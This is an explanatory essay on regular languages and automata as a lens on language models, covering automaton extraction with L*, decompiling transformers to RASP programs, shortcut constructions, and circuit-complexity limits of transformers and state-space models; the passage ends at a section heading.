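# Do results on regular languages explain how real language models work?

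## What is a regular language, and what would it mean for one to explain a language model?

A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite number of states can recognise. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (Merrill, 2021) traces the theory to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a model of artificial neurons that resembled such a machine. Stephen Kleene and Marvin Minsky developed the idea in the 1950s. Researchers now train small neural networks on regular languages, examine how the networks solve the task, and sometimes recover the machine that a network has learned. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from ordinary text and code instead. Whether the findings on small networks hold for them is an open question, and the answer depends a lot on what "hold" means.

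### Strings, states and the parity machine

A string is a finite sequence of symbols from a finite set called the alphabet. If the alphabet is {0, 1}, then 10110 is a string, and so is the empty string, which has no symbols. A formal language is any set of strings. It specifies only which strings belong to it and gives them no meanings, unlike a language in the ordinary sense.

Most languages worth studying contain infinitely many strings, so they have to be defined by a rule instead of a list. A finite automaton is one kind of rule. It has finitely many states, including a starting state and some accepting states, and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. The automaton reads a string from left to right, one symbol at a time, and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. A language is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the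 strings in it. Kleene proved that regular expressions, the basic form of the search patterns used in text editors, describe the same languages. For example, the pattern ab\* describes one a followed by any number of b's.

A standard example is parity, the set of bit strings with an odd number of 1s. Two states are enough:

| Current state | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd |
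| Odd (accepting) | Odd | Even |

On the string 10110, the machine starts in Even and then moves through Odd, Odd, Even, Odd and Odd. It ends in Odd, the accepting state, which is correct because the string has three 1s. The machine stores only whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, not the number itself, so it needs one bit of memory however long the string is.

A state is whatever the machine has to store about the input it has read so far. Two prefixes (beginnings of strings) u and v can share a state exactly when, for every continuation w, uw belongs to the language if and only if vw does. For parity, 1 and 10110 can share a state because both contain an odd number of 1s, so any continuation affects them equally. The prefixes 1 and 11 cannot, because with the empty continuation only one of them is in the language. In 1957 John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved that a language is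 regular if and only if this test sorts all prefixes into finitely many groups, and that the number of groups equals the number of states in the smallest deterministic automaton for the language.

The same condition shows why some languages are not regular. One example is the language of strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. The prefixes a, aa, aaa and so on all need different continuations to complete them, so no two can share a state, and no finite number of states is enough. Linguists have used similar arguments against the idea that English is regular.

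The condition has to cover every continuation because two different states can allow the same next symbols. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the whole board is full. The state is the number of disks in each column. Two boards with different counts but no full column allow the same next moves, and only a long continuation that fills a column on one board before the other can distinguish them. If the columns were 1,000 disks high, a model that ignored the board and picked a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of states. Agreement on the next symbol is therefore weak evidence that a model tracks the state.

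### Automata with probabilities

The parity machine only accepts or rejects. A language model assigns probabilities, and comparing the two requires an automaton that can do the same.

A weighted automaton is a finite automaton whose transitions have numerical weights. The weight of a path is the product of its starting weight, its transition weights and its stopping weight. The weight of a string is the sum of the weights of all paths that spell it. The weights are probabilities if none are negative, the starting weights sum to 1, and the weights leaving each state, including its stopping weight, also sum to 1. The smallest case has one state and one symbol, a. At each step, it either emits an a and stays in that state, with probability ½, or stops, with probability ½, so the string aaa has probability 1/16. This automaton is a language model as defined in the lecture notes *Formal Aspects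 of Language Modeling* (2023), because it gives a probability distribution over strings.

A hidden Markov model is a source that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, apply it to part-of-speech tagging, where the hidden states are categories such as noun and verb and the symbols are words. An observer who has read a prefix knows which state the parity machine is in, but usually cannot know the state of a hidden Markov model. The best the observer can do is assign a probability to each hidden state and revise it after every symbol. These probabilities make up the belief state.

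### What is inside a transformer

The terms carry over to text-trained models (language models trained on natural language or code, whatever their size) with a change of names. The symbols are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the alphabet is the model's vocabulary. A model builds up the probability of a string one token at a time, so that

p(aab) = p(a) × p(a | a) × p(b | aa) × p(end | aab).

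Each factor comes from a next-token distribution: the probabilities that the model gives to every possible next token after a particular prefix.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position, and each of its layers adds to that list. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions into the current one, and a smaller network that transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum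 to 1.

A recurrent network, an older kind of network, reads one symbol at a time and updates a vector that it carries to the next symbol. A transformer reading a prefix computes all positions in parallel, through a fixed number of layers, and each position can use everything before it. Nothing in this design obviously corresponds to a state passed from symbol to symbol, so even if a transformer gets parity right every time, it remains unclear where the state is, or whether the network has one.

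Researchers use probes to look for a property, such as "odd so far", in a model's internal activity. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the property from that activity. High accuracy shows that the activity contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word they spelled from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word in any interesting sense.

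Causal interventions come closer to showing what the model uses, because the researcher changes the internal activity and watches the output. In activation patching, a common method, the researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activity, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" with one component's activity replaced by the stored value. If the answer moves from Berlin towards Paris, that component carries information that matters for the answer. To test for parity, the researcher would copy activity from a run on an odd prefix into a run on an even prefix and check whether the model's later predictions flip as the two-state table requires.

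### Why researchers start from regular languages

Regular languages appeal to researchers mostly because the right answer is known. Sophie Hao, an interpretability researcher, has argued that our lack of a formal understanding of natural language makes it hard to verify systematically that a network generalises as intended, and that formal languages avoid this problem. For parity, a researcher can generate as many strings as the experiment needs, including strings far longer than those in training, and can check every output by running the automaton. The automaton's states also give the researcher a hypothesis about what to look for inside the network. Hao has also tested interpretability methods on recurrent networks designed to imitate automata, where the correct interpretation is fixed in advance.

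Artificial data also allow more control than a web-scale corpus. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) asked how many examples of a task a network needs to learn it. Because tasks in ordinary text overlap and have no clear boundaries, they sampled training strings from probabilistic automata instead. They also devised a way to set exactly how often the samples used a chosen part of an automaton without changing which automaton was used. In one set of experiments, on automata with dozens of states, the correlation between the number of examples and performance ran in the opposite direction from the trend in the controlled comparison. If simple correlation can mislead even in such a clean setting, similar correlations from natural text deserve some suspicion.

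Toy models give researchers more control, but they are less like the systems researchers want to understand. Millière and Buckner note that the toy models in much of this research may differ from large language models in architecture, training objective, data and size. Any of these differences could prevent a result about toy models from applying to large language models.

### Shared limits, shared mechanisms, shared description

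"Explain" can cover at least three claims about that link, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The claim of *shared limits* is that large models fail on the same tasks as small ones, and for the same reason. The usual candidate is parity. When Snæbjarnarson and colleagues trained networks on strings that included a parity task, the transformer's error levelled off, while an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) kept improving with more examples until its error was about a tenth of the transformer's. Some limits of this kind follow from proofs about the architecture, and a proof that covers every possible setting of the weights also covers those of a large trained model. This makes shared limits the easiest of the three claims to extend from small models to large ones, provided that the proof is about transformers as people build them. Hao's result is about an idealised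 transformer with "hard" attention, in which a head puts all its attention on the highest-scoring position, whereas real heads spread it across positions. When a large model does fail on a long parity string, the architecture is only one possible cause, because the model may also have seen few such strings.

The claim of *shared mechanisms* concerns how the computation works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "mechanism" to mean the organisation of internal activity and operations that together produce a behaviour. Researchers often describe a mechanism as a circuit, meaning the particular components and connections that produce the behaviour. The survey distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the idea that independently trained networks converge. In the weak version, they arrive at the same algorithms, perhaps encoded differently. In the strong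 version, the internal representations themselves converge. The survey finds support for the weak version in attention patterns and circuits that recur across models and scales, and much less for the strong one, where the usual similarity measures have proved fragile. The weak version would be enough for most of what people hope to learn from regular languages, but it would still have to hold between a network trained on bit strings and one trained on the web, which differ more than two models trained on similar text.

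The claim of *shared description* is that a finite or weighted automaton describes what a large model does, regardless of how the model works internally. *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* (2023) gives the strictest standard, under which a language model is finite-state if some probabilistic automaton assigns every string the same probability as the model does. Vafa and colleagues use a looser standard that ignores the probabilities. Under their definition, a model recovers an automaton if, after any valid prefix, it can generate exactly the sequences that the automaton allows.

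The existence of a matching automaton means very little on its own. Merrill points out that one can always build an automaton that fits a finite sample of labelled strings by giving each string its own branch in a tree of states, but such an automaton will not generalise to new strings. Even an automaton that matches the model on every string can be uninformative. A model whose predictions depend only on the last 1,000 tokens is finite-state, with one state for each possible window of text, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives it roughly 10^4,699 states. A matching automaton becomes interesting when it is small enough to study and still predicts the model on strings that were not used to build it.

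To explain a language model, an automaton also has to describe the model itself. *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) builds a finite automaton from demonstrations of a robot's task and from a language model's answers of "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about which sequences of moves the robot's instructions permit. The automaton describes the robot's task. The language model only supplied answers about the rules, and any kind of internal process could have produced them.

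The philosophers Millière and Buckner distinguish a mechanistic explanation, which shows how the parts of a system produce a phenomenon, from a re-description of the phenomenon in other terms. An automaton that only matches a model's outputs is a re-description, though it could still be useful, for example in predicting where the model will go wrong. To be a mechanistic explanation, its states would also have to correspond to something inside the network, and changing it would have to change the output as the automaton's table predicts.

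## How is an automaton extracted from a neural network?

Researchers first extracted automata from recurrent networks, where the vector carried from one symbol to the next serves as the state. These networks produce far more distinct vectors than an automaton needs states. Two prefixes that lead to the same state in the parity machine usually produce slightly different vectors in the network, so an extraction method has to group the vectors that count as the same state.

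In 1996 Christian Omlin and Lee Giles extracted automata by dividing the range of each number in the network's vector into equal intervals. This divides the space of vectors into boxes, and each box is treated as a state. Their method starts in the box that holds the network's initial vector, feeds in each symbol of the alphabet, records which box the new vector lands in, and repeats this from every new box it reaches. Other researchers used k-means clustering, which gathers nearby vectors into groups, with the number of groups chosen beforehand. Both methods fix the division before extraction begins and don't correct it if a box or group turns out to hold vectors that behave differently.

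The number of boxes also grows quickly with the length of the vectors. Omlin and Giles worked with networks whose vectors had 8 numbers. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried equal intervals on networks with 50 or more, where even two intervals per number give at least 2^50 boxes. The method had not finished after 1,000 seconds, and the incomplete automata often had over 60,000 states, for languages that need only ten. They proposed learning the automaton from the network's outputs instead, using L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987.

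### L\* on a small example

L\* recovers an unknown regular language by putting two kinds of query to a source of answers that Angluin called the teacher. For a membership query, the teacher states whether a given string is in the language. For an equivalence query, it states whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, must provide a counterexample, which is a string that the automaton classifies wrongly.

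The strings of a's and b's in which the number of a's is divisible by 3 form a regular language. The empty string, b and abaa are in this language, while a and aab are not. L\* uses an observation table to record which strings are in the language. Each row is labelled with a prefix and each column with a suffix, and the cell contains 1 if the prefix followed by the suffix is in the language and 0 otherwise. Two prefixes with different rows need different states, because some suffix in the table completes one of them to a string in the language but not the other. This is the Myhill–Nerode test, applied only to the suffixes collected so far.

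Some prefixes in the table stand for states. The table also has a row for each of these prefixes extended by one symbol, and these rows give the transitions. Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*, set out two conditions the table must meet before L\* can build an automaton from it. The table is closed if every extended prefix has the same row as some state prefix, so that every transition leads to a state. It is consistent if any two state prefixes with equal rows still have equal rows after the same symbol is added to both, so that no transition leads to two different states.

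L\* starts with the empty string as its only state prefix and suffix. The empty string and its extension `b` each get a 1, and its extension `a` gets a 0. No state prefix has the row 0, so the table is not closed, and L\* adds `a` to the state prefixes. The new extensions `aa` and `ab` both get a 0, which closes the table. The first hypothesis therefore has two states. The machine starts in an accepting state and stays there when it reads `b`. When it reads `a`, it moves to a rejecting state that it never leaves. It accepts exactly the strings that contain no `a`.

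That is wrong, and the equivalence query returns a counterexample, say aaa, which is in the language although the hypothesis rejects it. L\* adds aaa and all its prefixes to the state prefixes. Now a and aa have the same row, 0, but one more a turns them into aa, which gets a 0, and aaa, which gets a 1. The table is inconsistent, so L\* adds the suffix a as a second column:

| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by a | Remainder of the number of a's |
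|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| aa | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| aaa | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ab | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| aab | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| aaaa | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| aaab | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is for the reader, and L\* has no access to it. The table is closed and consistent and has three distinct rows, so the second hypothesis has three states. Each a moves the machine to the next state in a cycle, each b leaves it in the same state, and only the state with the row 1, 0 accepts. The second equivalence query confirms the machine. The run took 14 different membership queries and two equivalence queries.

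### Why a network can answer only one of the two queries

Weiss and colleagues used the trained network as the teacher. To answer a membership query, one runs the network on the string and checks whether it accepts. The answer is always correct, because the aim is to describe the language the network accepts, which may differ from the language its trainers intended.

An equivalence query, by contrast, covers infinitely many strings, so one disagreement can refute a hypothesis but no finite number of agreements can confirm it. Mascherbauer and Aichernig wrote L\* in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs, and proved that it stops after finitely many steps for any teacher whose language is regular and whose counterexamples are genuine. They also proved that the resulting automaton never has more states than the smallest correct one. To prove that it is correct, they had to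 assume further that the teacher never approves a wrong hypothesis. A teacher that tests random strings does not meet this assumption. A neural network is even less reliable as a teacher, because the language it accepts may not be regular, in which case L\* is not guaranteed to stop.

Weiss and colleagues used the hidden vectors to look for counterexamples. They built a second, rougher automaton in the style of Omlin and Giles, starting with all vectors in one region, and explored it alongside the hypothesis from L\*. They ran the network on any string where the two conflicted. If the hypothesis was wrong, the string was a counterexample. If the rough automaton was wrong, they trained a small classifier to split the region responsible in two and started the comparison again. Every counterexample found this way is genuine, but the two automata can agree and still both differ from the network.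 In one run, the procedure found no counterexample to a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

On the Tomita grammars, seven small regular languages long used as a benchmark, the extraction method recovered the right automaton from every network in under two seconds. For networks trained on random ten-state languages, eight of the nine extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and the ninth had 155. On average, the automata agreed with the networks on 99.9% of random strings of 1,000 symbols.

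Failed extractions are at least as informative as successful ones. One LSTM had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the extraction found that the network accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign. The same run shows the main weakness of L\*, which treats every answer from the network as exact. The automaton has to reproduce each stray error, so it keeps growing. The last hypothesis for the email network had 134 states and was barely better than chance on the training strings. A large automaton may therefore mean only that the network makes occasional errors.

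### Two attempts on small transformers

With a transformer, researchers first have to decide what should play the part of the state. Two studies from 2024 took different routes.

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, put a recurrent network in between. They trained small versions of BERT, a transformer that reads a whole string at once and can give a single verdict on it, to classify strings from 16 regular languages. They then trained a recurrent network to imitate both BERT's verdicts and the vector from which BERT computes them, and ran the procedure of Weiss and colleagues on the imitation. Their test data were balanced, so about half of the strings belonged to the language and guessing would score about 50%. A selection of their results:

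| Language | BERT agrees with the language | Recurrent network agrees with BERT | Automaton agrees with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No three 0s in a row (Tomita 4) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced brackets, depth at most 4 | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| Tomita 3 | 92.2% | 90.0% | 97.3% |
| Number of 0s minus number of 1s divisible by 3 (Tomita 6) | 50.2% | 52.9% | 76.0% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 47.8% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
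| Parity | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |

On the eight languages that BERT learned perfectly, the automaton matched it perfectly. Where BERT learned the language imperfectly, Zhang and colleagues put the agreement at around 90%, although the figures in their main set-up are between 95% and 99%. When they switched to the related models ALBERT and DistilBERT, or to other kinds of recurrent network, agreement on Tomita 3 ranged from 87% to 95%. On the languages that BERT failed to learn, agreement was mostly between 69% and 76%.

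In the parity row, BERT did no better than chance and the recurrent network matched BERT only half the time, yet the automaton extracted from that recurrent network matched BERT almost perfectly. BERT may have classified nearly every string the same way, in which case an automaton with a single state would match it. Since the recurrent network did not imitate BERT faithfully, its imitation cannot explain the automaton's agreement with BERT. High agreement with a network is also weak evidence of insight if the network is doing something trivial.

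Zhang and colleagues also noticed that the automata extracted for badly learned languages had around 30 states, although the languages themselves need fewer than 10. They took this as evidence that transformers memorise long patterns instead of generalising. They may be right, but L\* would probably produce oversized automata from any unreliable network, as it did from the LSTM trained on email addresses.

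Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, object that an automaton obtained in this way reflects the states of the recurrent network, not those of the transformer. They consider the recurrent network unnecessary, because a transformer that labels every prefix correctly must, in effect, compute the state the automaton would reach after the whole prefix, even if it never steps through the states in between. They applied the procedure directly to the transformer's activity just before its output layer. Instead of the original L\*, they used a special case of an existing extension, which learns Moore machines. These are finite automata whose states carry labels from any finite set, not just "accept" or "reject", so the method also covers networks trained on other tasks, such as predicting which symbols may come next.

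They trained one-layer transformers on strings of 32 symbols and tested them on strings of 100. For five of the seven languages, they recovered the target machine in all three runs. Parity again produced the odd result. In two of three runs the method returned the correct parity machine, although the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average and did no better than chance by the end of the long strings. The search for counterexamples presumably tried only short strings, on which the transformers were right. In those two runs the automaton matched the language but not the network, the reverse of the parity result in the other study.

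Extraction was more useful when Adriaensen and Maene used it to diagnose a training method. Many studies train networks only on strings that belong to the language. This causes trouble if the language has what Adriaensen and Maene call a garbage state, a rejecting state that the machine can never leave. For the language of strings that contain only 1s, a single 0 leads there. No accepted string passes through a garbage state, so the training data contains no examples of one. Transformers trained this way got none of the last ten positions right on the test strings for that language, while the extracted machines matched the transformers on every one. Those machines were the target machine without its garbage state, so they showed how the networks had failed, which the test score alone did not.

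A common measure of success, sequence accuracy, can hide this kind of error completely. Under this measure, a network accepts a string if it marks each symbol, and then the end of the string, as a permitted continuation. Suppose a string closes a bracket that was never opened. A network that marks that symbol as forbidden has rejected the string, whatever it predicts afterwards. It could continue as though the illegal bracket had never appeared, and so have learned a different language, but still get a perfect score. Adriaensen and Maene give an example, a machine for walking along a row of squares, where a step into the wall leaves the walker in place. With suitable labels, this machine scores perfectly on brackets of limited depth.

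In all these studies, the automaton comes from the observation table, which contains only the network's outputs. The internal activity helps to find counterexamples, but no one changed that activity to see whether the network's later answers followed the automaton's transitions. L\* therefore gives a description of behaviour on the strings that the search covered, and networks that work in different ways could yield the same automaton. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their state transitions a simulation, since a transformer makes no such transitions.

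### Rewriting the transformer as a program

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) starts from the weights instead of the outputs. RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. In the paper's version, a program begins with two variables, the token at each position and the position itself. One operation scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, and a second uses those scores to take a weighted average over positions, as an attention head does. A third transforms each position separately, and a fourth turns the result into logits.

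The first step is to translate the transformer into a program. A transformer's residual stream is a sum of contributions, each of which has taken a particular path through the attention heads. The program gives every path its own variable, which keeps most variables readable. For instance, a variable that began with the tokens still has one entry per symbol of the alphabet. Layer normalisation prevents the contributions from being separated, because it rescales the residual stream by an amount that depends on everything in it. The method replaces it with a fixed rescaling, and works only if this replacement preserves the network's output.

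The translated program is faithful but usually far too long to read. For a transformer with four layers and four heads per layer, trained to find the most frequent character in a string, it would have 16,201,616 lines. The second step prunes the program by causal intervention. The researchers replace a contribution with a constant, which removes any information it carried, and keep the replacement if the output stays nearly the same. In practice, they train a gate on every connection, with a penalty for each gate that stays open, and begin with coarse groups of connections so that they never have to write out the full program. Where possible, they then replace the remaining matrices with simple named operations such as "the same token" or "the previous position". They count the result as a success if its predictions match the original network's at every relevant position on at least 90% of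 strings.

The 16 million lines were reduced to three, which average the tokens into a histogram, use the histogram as the logits, and turn the logits into a prediction. A one-layer transformer trained on the same task had a 56-line translation, which was reduced to an equivalent three-line program.

Huang and colleagues trained their transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. Whether a short program came out depended largely on length generalisation:

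| Tasks | Showed length generalisation | Of these, yielded a program | No length generalisation | Of these, yielded a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks (sorting, copying, parity and others) | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 regular languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Parity was among the failures. Huang and colleagues think the method failed on networks without length generalisation because those networks probably contain no short program. The other five failures are a reason not to infer too much from a missing program. Those five networks were perfect on strings of up to 150 symbols, and the method failed because they depended on the real layer normalisation. Theory does predict one of these five failures, since C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting, cannot express the language of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0. The link between length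 generalisation and successful extraction also weakens when the random starting weights change. In one copying task, all ten retrained networks showed length generalisation, but only seven yielded programs.

The programs recovered for regular languages do not look like automata. The automaton for brackets with depth at most 4 needs a state for each depth from 0 to 4, plus a garbage state, and moves up or down one depth with each bracket. Zhang and colleagues extracted exactly this automaton from BERT. Huang and colleagues recovered a different program from their transformer for the same language. It takes an equal-weighted average of all the tokens so far, which gives the proportions of opening and closing brackets. It permits an opening bracket while the openings exceed the closings by fewer than four, a closing bracket while there are more openings than closings, and the end of the string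 when the two are equal. It never passes a depth from one position to the next. L\* applied to this transformer could at best have returned the automaton, which would have predicted the outputs well but given the wrong idea of how the network produces them.

The language (aa)\*, which consists of strings of an even number of a's, gives a similar result. Its automaton flips between two states. The recovered program looks up the position of the marker at the start of the string and checks whether the current position is an even distance away. This works because every symbol is an a, so the distance equals the count. The parity language mixes 0s in among the 1s, so position no longer determines whether the number of 1s is even.

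These programs are closer to mechanistic explanations than anything L\* produces, because they come from the network's weights and the pruning tests which parts matter to the output. They are still approximations. A program can pass while failing to account for 10% of strings, and it describes the network after the researchers altered its layer normalisation. Named operations could replace only 34% of the scoring steps and 19% of the steps that transform each position separately, and people had to interpret the rest from plots of the numbers. The results seem fairly stable. For 17 of 21 networks, every pruning run that met the 90% standard kept either a subset or a superset of the connections in the published program.

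All of this work concerns transformers with at most four layers, each trained on one task. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, because its training data are so varied, but they think it might contain short programs for particular tasks. They are hopeful because the program they recovered for copying strings without repeated tokens is an induction circuit, which other researchers had already found in models trained on ordinary text. In an induction circuit, one attention step labels each position with the token before it, and a second finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieves the token that followed it.

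## How do transformers process regular languages?

Huang and colleagues' transformer for nested brackets averaged over all the earlier brackets instead of keeping a running count of the depth. Transformers have to do something like this on long strings. An automaton reads 1,000 symbols in 1,000 sequential steps, but a transformer with 12 layers has only 12 sequential steps, however long the string is. If it copied the automaton by using one layer per symbol, it would run out of layers after 12 symbols.

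### Composing functions instead of following states

In an automaton, each symbol defines a function that takes any current state to the next one. A network can combine the functions of two neighbouring symbols into one function without knowing the automaton's state before the first symbol.

Suppose a coin lies under one of three cups, at positions 1, 2 and 3. The symbol L swaps the cups at positions 1 and 2, and R swaps the cups at positions 2 and 3. The coin's position is the state. L takes 1 to 2, 2 to 1 and 3 to 3, so we can write it as 213. In the same notation, R is 132. L followed by R takes 1 to 2 and then to 3, 2 to 1, and 3 to 2, so the pair LR is the single function 312.

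For the string LRLRRLLL, combining neighbours in pairs gives the answer in three rounds:

| Round | Functions that remain |
|---|---|
| Start | 213, 132, 213, 132, 132, 213, 213, 213 |
| 1 | 312, 312, 231, 123 |
| 2 | 231, 231 |
| 3 | 312 |

The last function takes a coin that starts at 1 to 3, one that starts at 2 to 1, and one that starts at 3 to 2. Following the coin swap by swap gives the same answer in eight steps. Doubling the length of the string adds only one round, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 swaps.

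The method works because composition is associative, so grouping doesn't affect the result. Order still matters, since LR is 312 but RL is 231. A language model needs the state after every prefix, not only at the end, and an associative scan provides this in the same number of rounds. In round one, each position combines its function with the one from the position before it. In later rounds it reaches back two positions, then four, then eight. A transformer layer can carry out one round, using an attention head to fetch the earlier function and the position-wise network to compose the two.

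Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, call a network a shortcut if it reproduces an automaton's states and its depth, the number of layers, grows more slowly than the length of the string. They also want the width to grow no faster than a polynomial in the length, because a network of unlimited width could memorise the answer for every possible string, including all 2^100 bit strings of length 100. They proved that every finite automaton has a shortcut with depth proportional to the logarithm of the length.

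### Counting takes even fewer layers

Many automata don't need the rounds. For parity, for example, a single attention head can average over all positions to get the proportion of 1s. The position-wise network can then compute how many 1s there are and whether that number is odd.

The three cups also reduce to counting. Treat the positions as numbers modulo 3, so that 0 means position 3. L then takes a coin at x to −x, and R takes it to 2 − x. Each swap reverses the sign of everything before it, so for a string of even length the coin moves by

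2 × (number of R's at even places − number of R's at odd places), modulo 3.

LRLRRLLL has two R's at even places (2 and 4) and one at an odd place (5), so the shift is 2 × (2 − 1) = 2. This again takes 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2. A transformer with information about which places are even could compute this in a few layers, however long the string, without ever representing where the coin is along the way.

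The general result rests on a theorem that Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published in 1965: any finite automaton can be broken into simpler parts, much as a whole number can be factored into primes. An automaton is "solvable" if each part is either a modular counter or a memory unit that holds the last value written. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate any solvable automaton with a depth that depends on the number of states but not on the length of the string. They found even shallower solutions for some automata. For example, two layers are enough to simulate a walker on a row of squares with a wall at each end, however long the row.

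A proof that a solution exists does not show that training will find it. To test whether it does, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers of 1 to 16 layers to predict an automaton's state after each symbol in random strings of 100 symbols. They tested 19 automata, and for each one the best model got more than 99% of states right on new strings. They generally reported the best of 20 training runs, and training was unstable, so the experiment shows that gradient descent can find shortcuts but not that it does so reliably. The more complicated automata needed deeper networks, as the theory suggests.

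The experiment does not show which shortcut each network found. The researchers found some attention heads that spread their attention evenly, as counting requires, and others that located the walker's last contact with a wall. But they interpreted only a few simple models and did not claim that the networks matched the constructions in the proofs.

### Where shortcuts break

The clearest evidence about mechanism comes from the networks' errors. A network that computes parity by counting 1s has to learn which counts are odd, and it can learn this only for counts that appear in training. In random bit strings of length 100, the count is usually near 50. When Liu and colleagues changed the share of 1s in the test strings, the network's accuracy fell on counts that training had rarely covered, while an LSTM's accuracy stayed perfect. The parity automaton keeps no count, so it cannot predict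 where the network will fail, even if the two agree on familiar strings.

Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training. Shifting the position numbers at random during training reduced the drop but did not eliminate it, so the drop was only partly due to later positions that the network had not been trained on. Training the transformer to write out the state after each symbol and to attend mainly to recent tokens kept it accurate on longer strings. The model then worked like a recurrent network, but it needed one generation step for every symbol.

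### Five cups

All the possible rearrangements of three or four cups break down into modular counters, but those of five cups do not, for the same algebraic reason that fifth-degree equations have no general formula. This makes the five-cup automaton non-solvable, so the constant-depth construction does not apply to it.

Whether any other constant-depth method could work is a question about circuits. TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates, including gates that test whether at least k of their inputs are on. Transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, provided that the precision of their numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the string's length. NC1 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows no faster than the logarithm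 of the input's length. It contains TC0 and every regular language. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. If a fixed-depth transformer could do this for strings of every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe that they differ, but nobody had proved it by August 2026, when Yang, Veseli and colleagues called it a 40-year-old open problem in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*.

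Open problems were less likely than usual to stay open that autumn. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a blog post of 25 November, described several results that AI systems had just proved. One was a lower bound on the computation needed to multiply matrices, which he had not expected to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. None of the results in his post separates TC0 from NC1, and no such proof appears to have come out by early December, so the limit on five cups is still conditional on the two classes being different.

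The theorem also applies only to unbounded length. Twenty rounds of composition cover about a million swaps, so a model with several dozen layers has, in principle, enough depth for any list of swaps that a user is likely to type. Liu and colleagues' small transformers learned five-object permutations at length 100. If a large model loses track after 30 swaps, the theorem doesn't explain the failure, and finding the cause requires experiments on what pretrained models have learned.

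### State-space models have the same limit

Some newer architectures seem to avoid the problem by carrying a state forward, as recurrent networks do. In a state-space model, each layer updates a vector h with each new input x by the rule

h_new = A h_old + B x,

where A and B are matrices. Unlike the update in a traditional recurrent network, this one is linear, which allows a computer to process the whole string in parallel.

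Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that two well-known designs, S4 and Mamba, are nevertheless confined to TC0, under the same assumption about precision. An early symbol's contribution to the current vector depends on the product of all the A matrices since then. In S4, A is the same at every step, so the product is a power of one matrix. In Mamba, A depends on the input but is diagonal, so the product reduces to multiplying ordinary numbers. A fixed-depth circuit with counting gates can compute either product. Multiplying diagonal matrices gives the same result in any order, so the product can't distinguish L followed by R from R followed by L, which have different results in the cups example.

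Letting A be any matrix, and letting it depend on the input, is a small change that fixes this. The layer can then store each symbol's function as a matrix, and multiplying the matrices composes the functions. Merrill and colleagues proved that one such layer can recognise any regular language.

They then compared the architectures on three groups with 60 elements each. The first was the set of five-object permutations that an even number of swaps can produce, which is non-solvable. The second was solvable but depended on order, and the third was addition modulo 60. For each string length, they looked for the smallest number of layers that gave more than 90% accuracy. A one-layer recurrent network and the repaired state-space model learned all three groups at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the strings grew, on both the first and second groups. Circuits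 in TC0 can handle the second group, so the complexity limit cannot explain that result by itself. Either these architectures cover only part of TC0, or a constant-depth solution exists but is hard to learn through training.

### C-RASP, a language for counting programs

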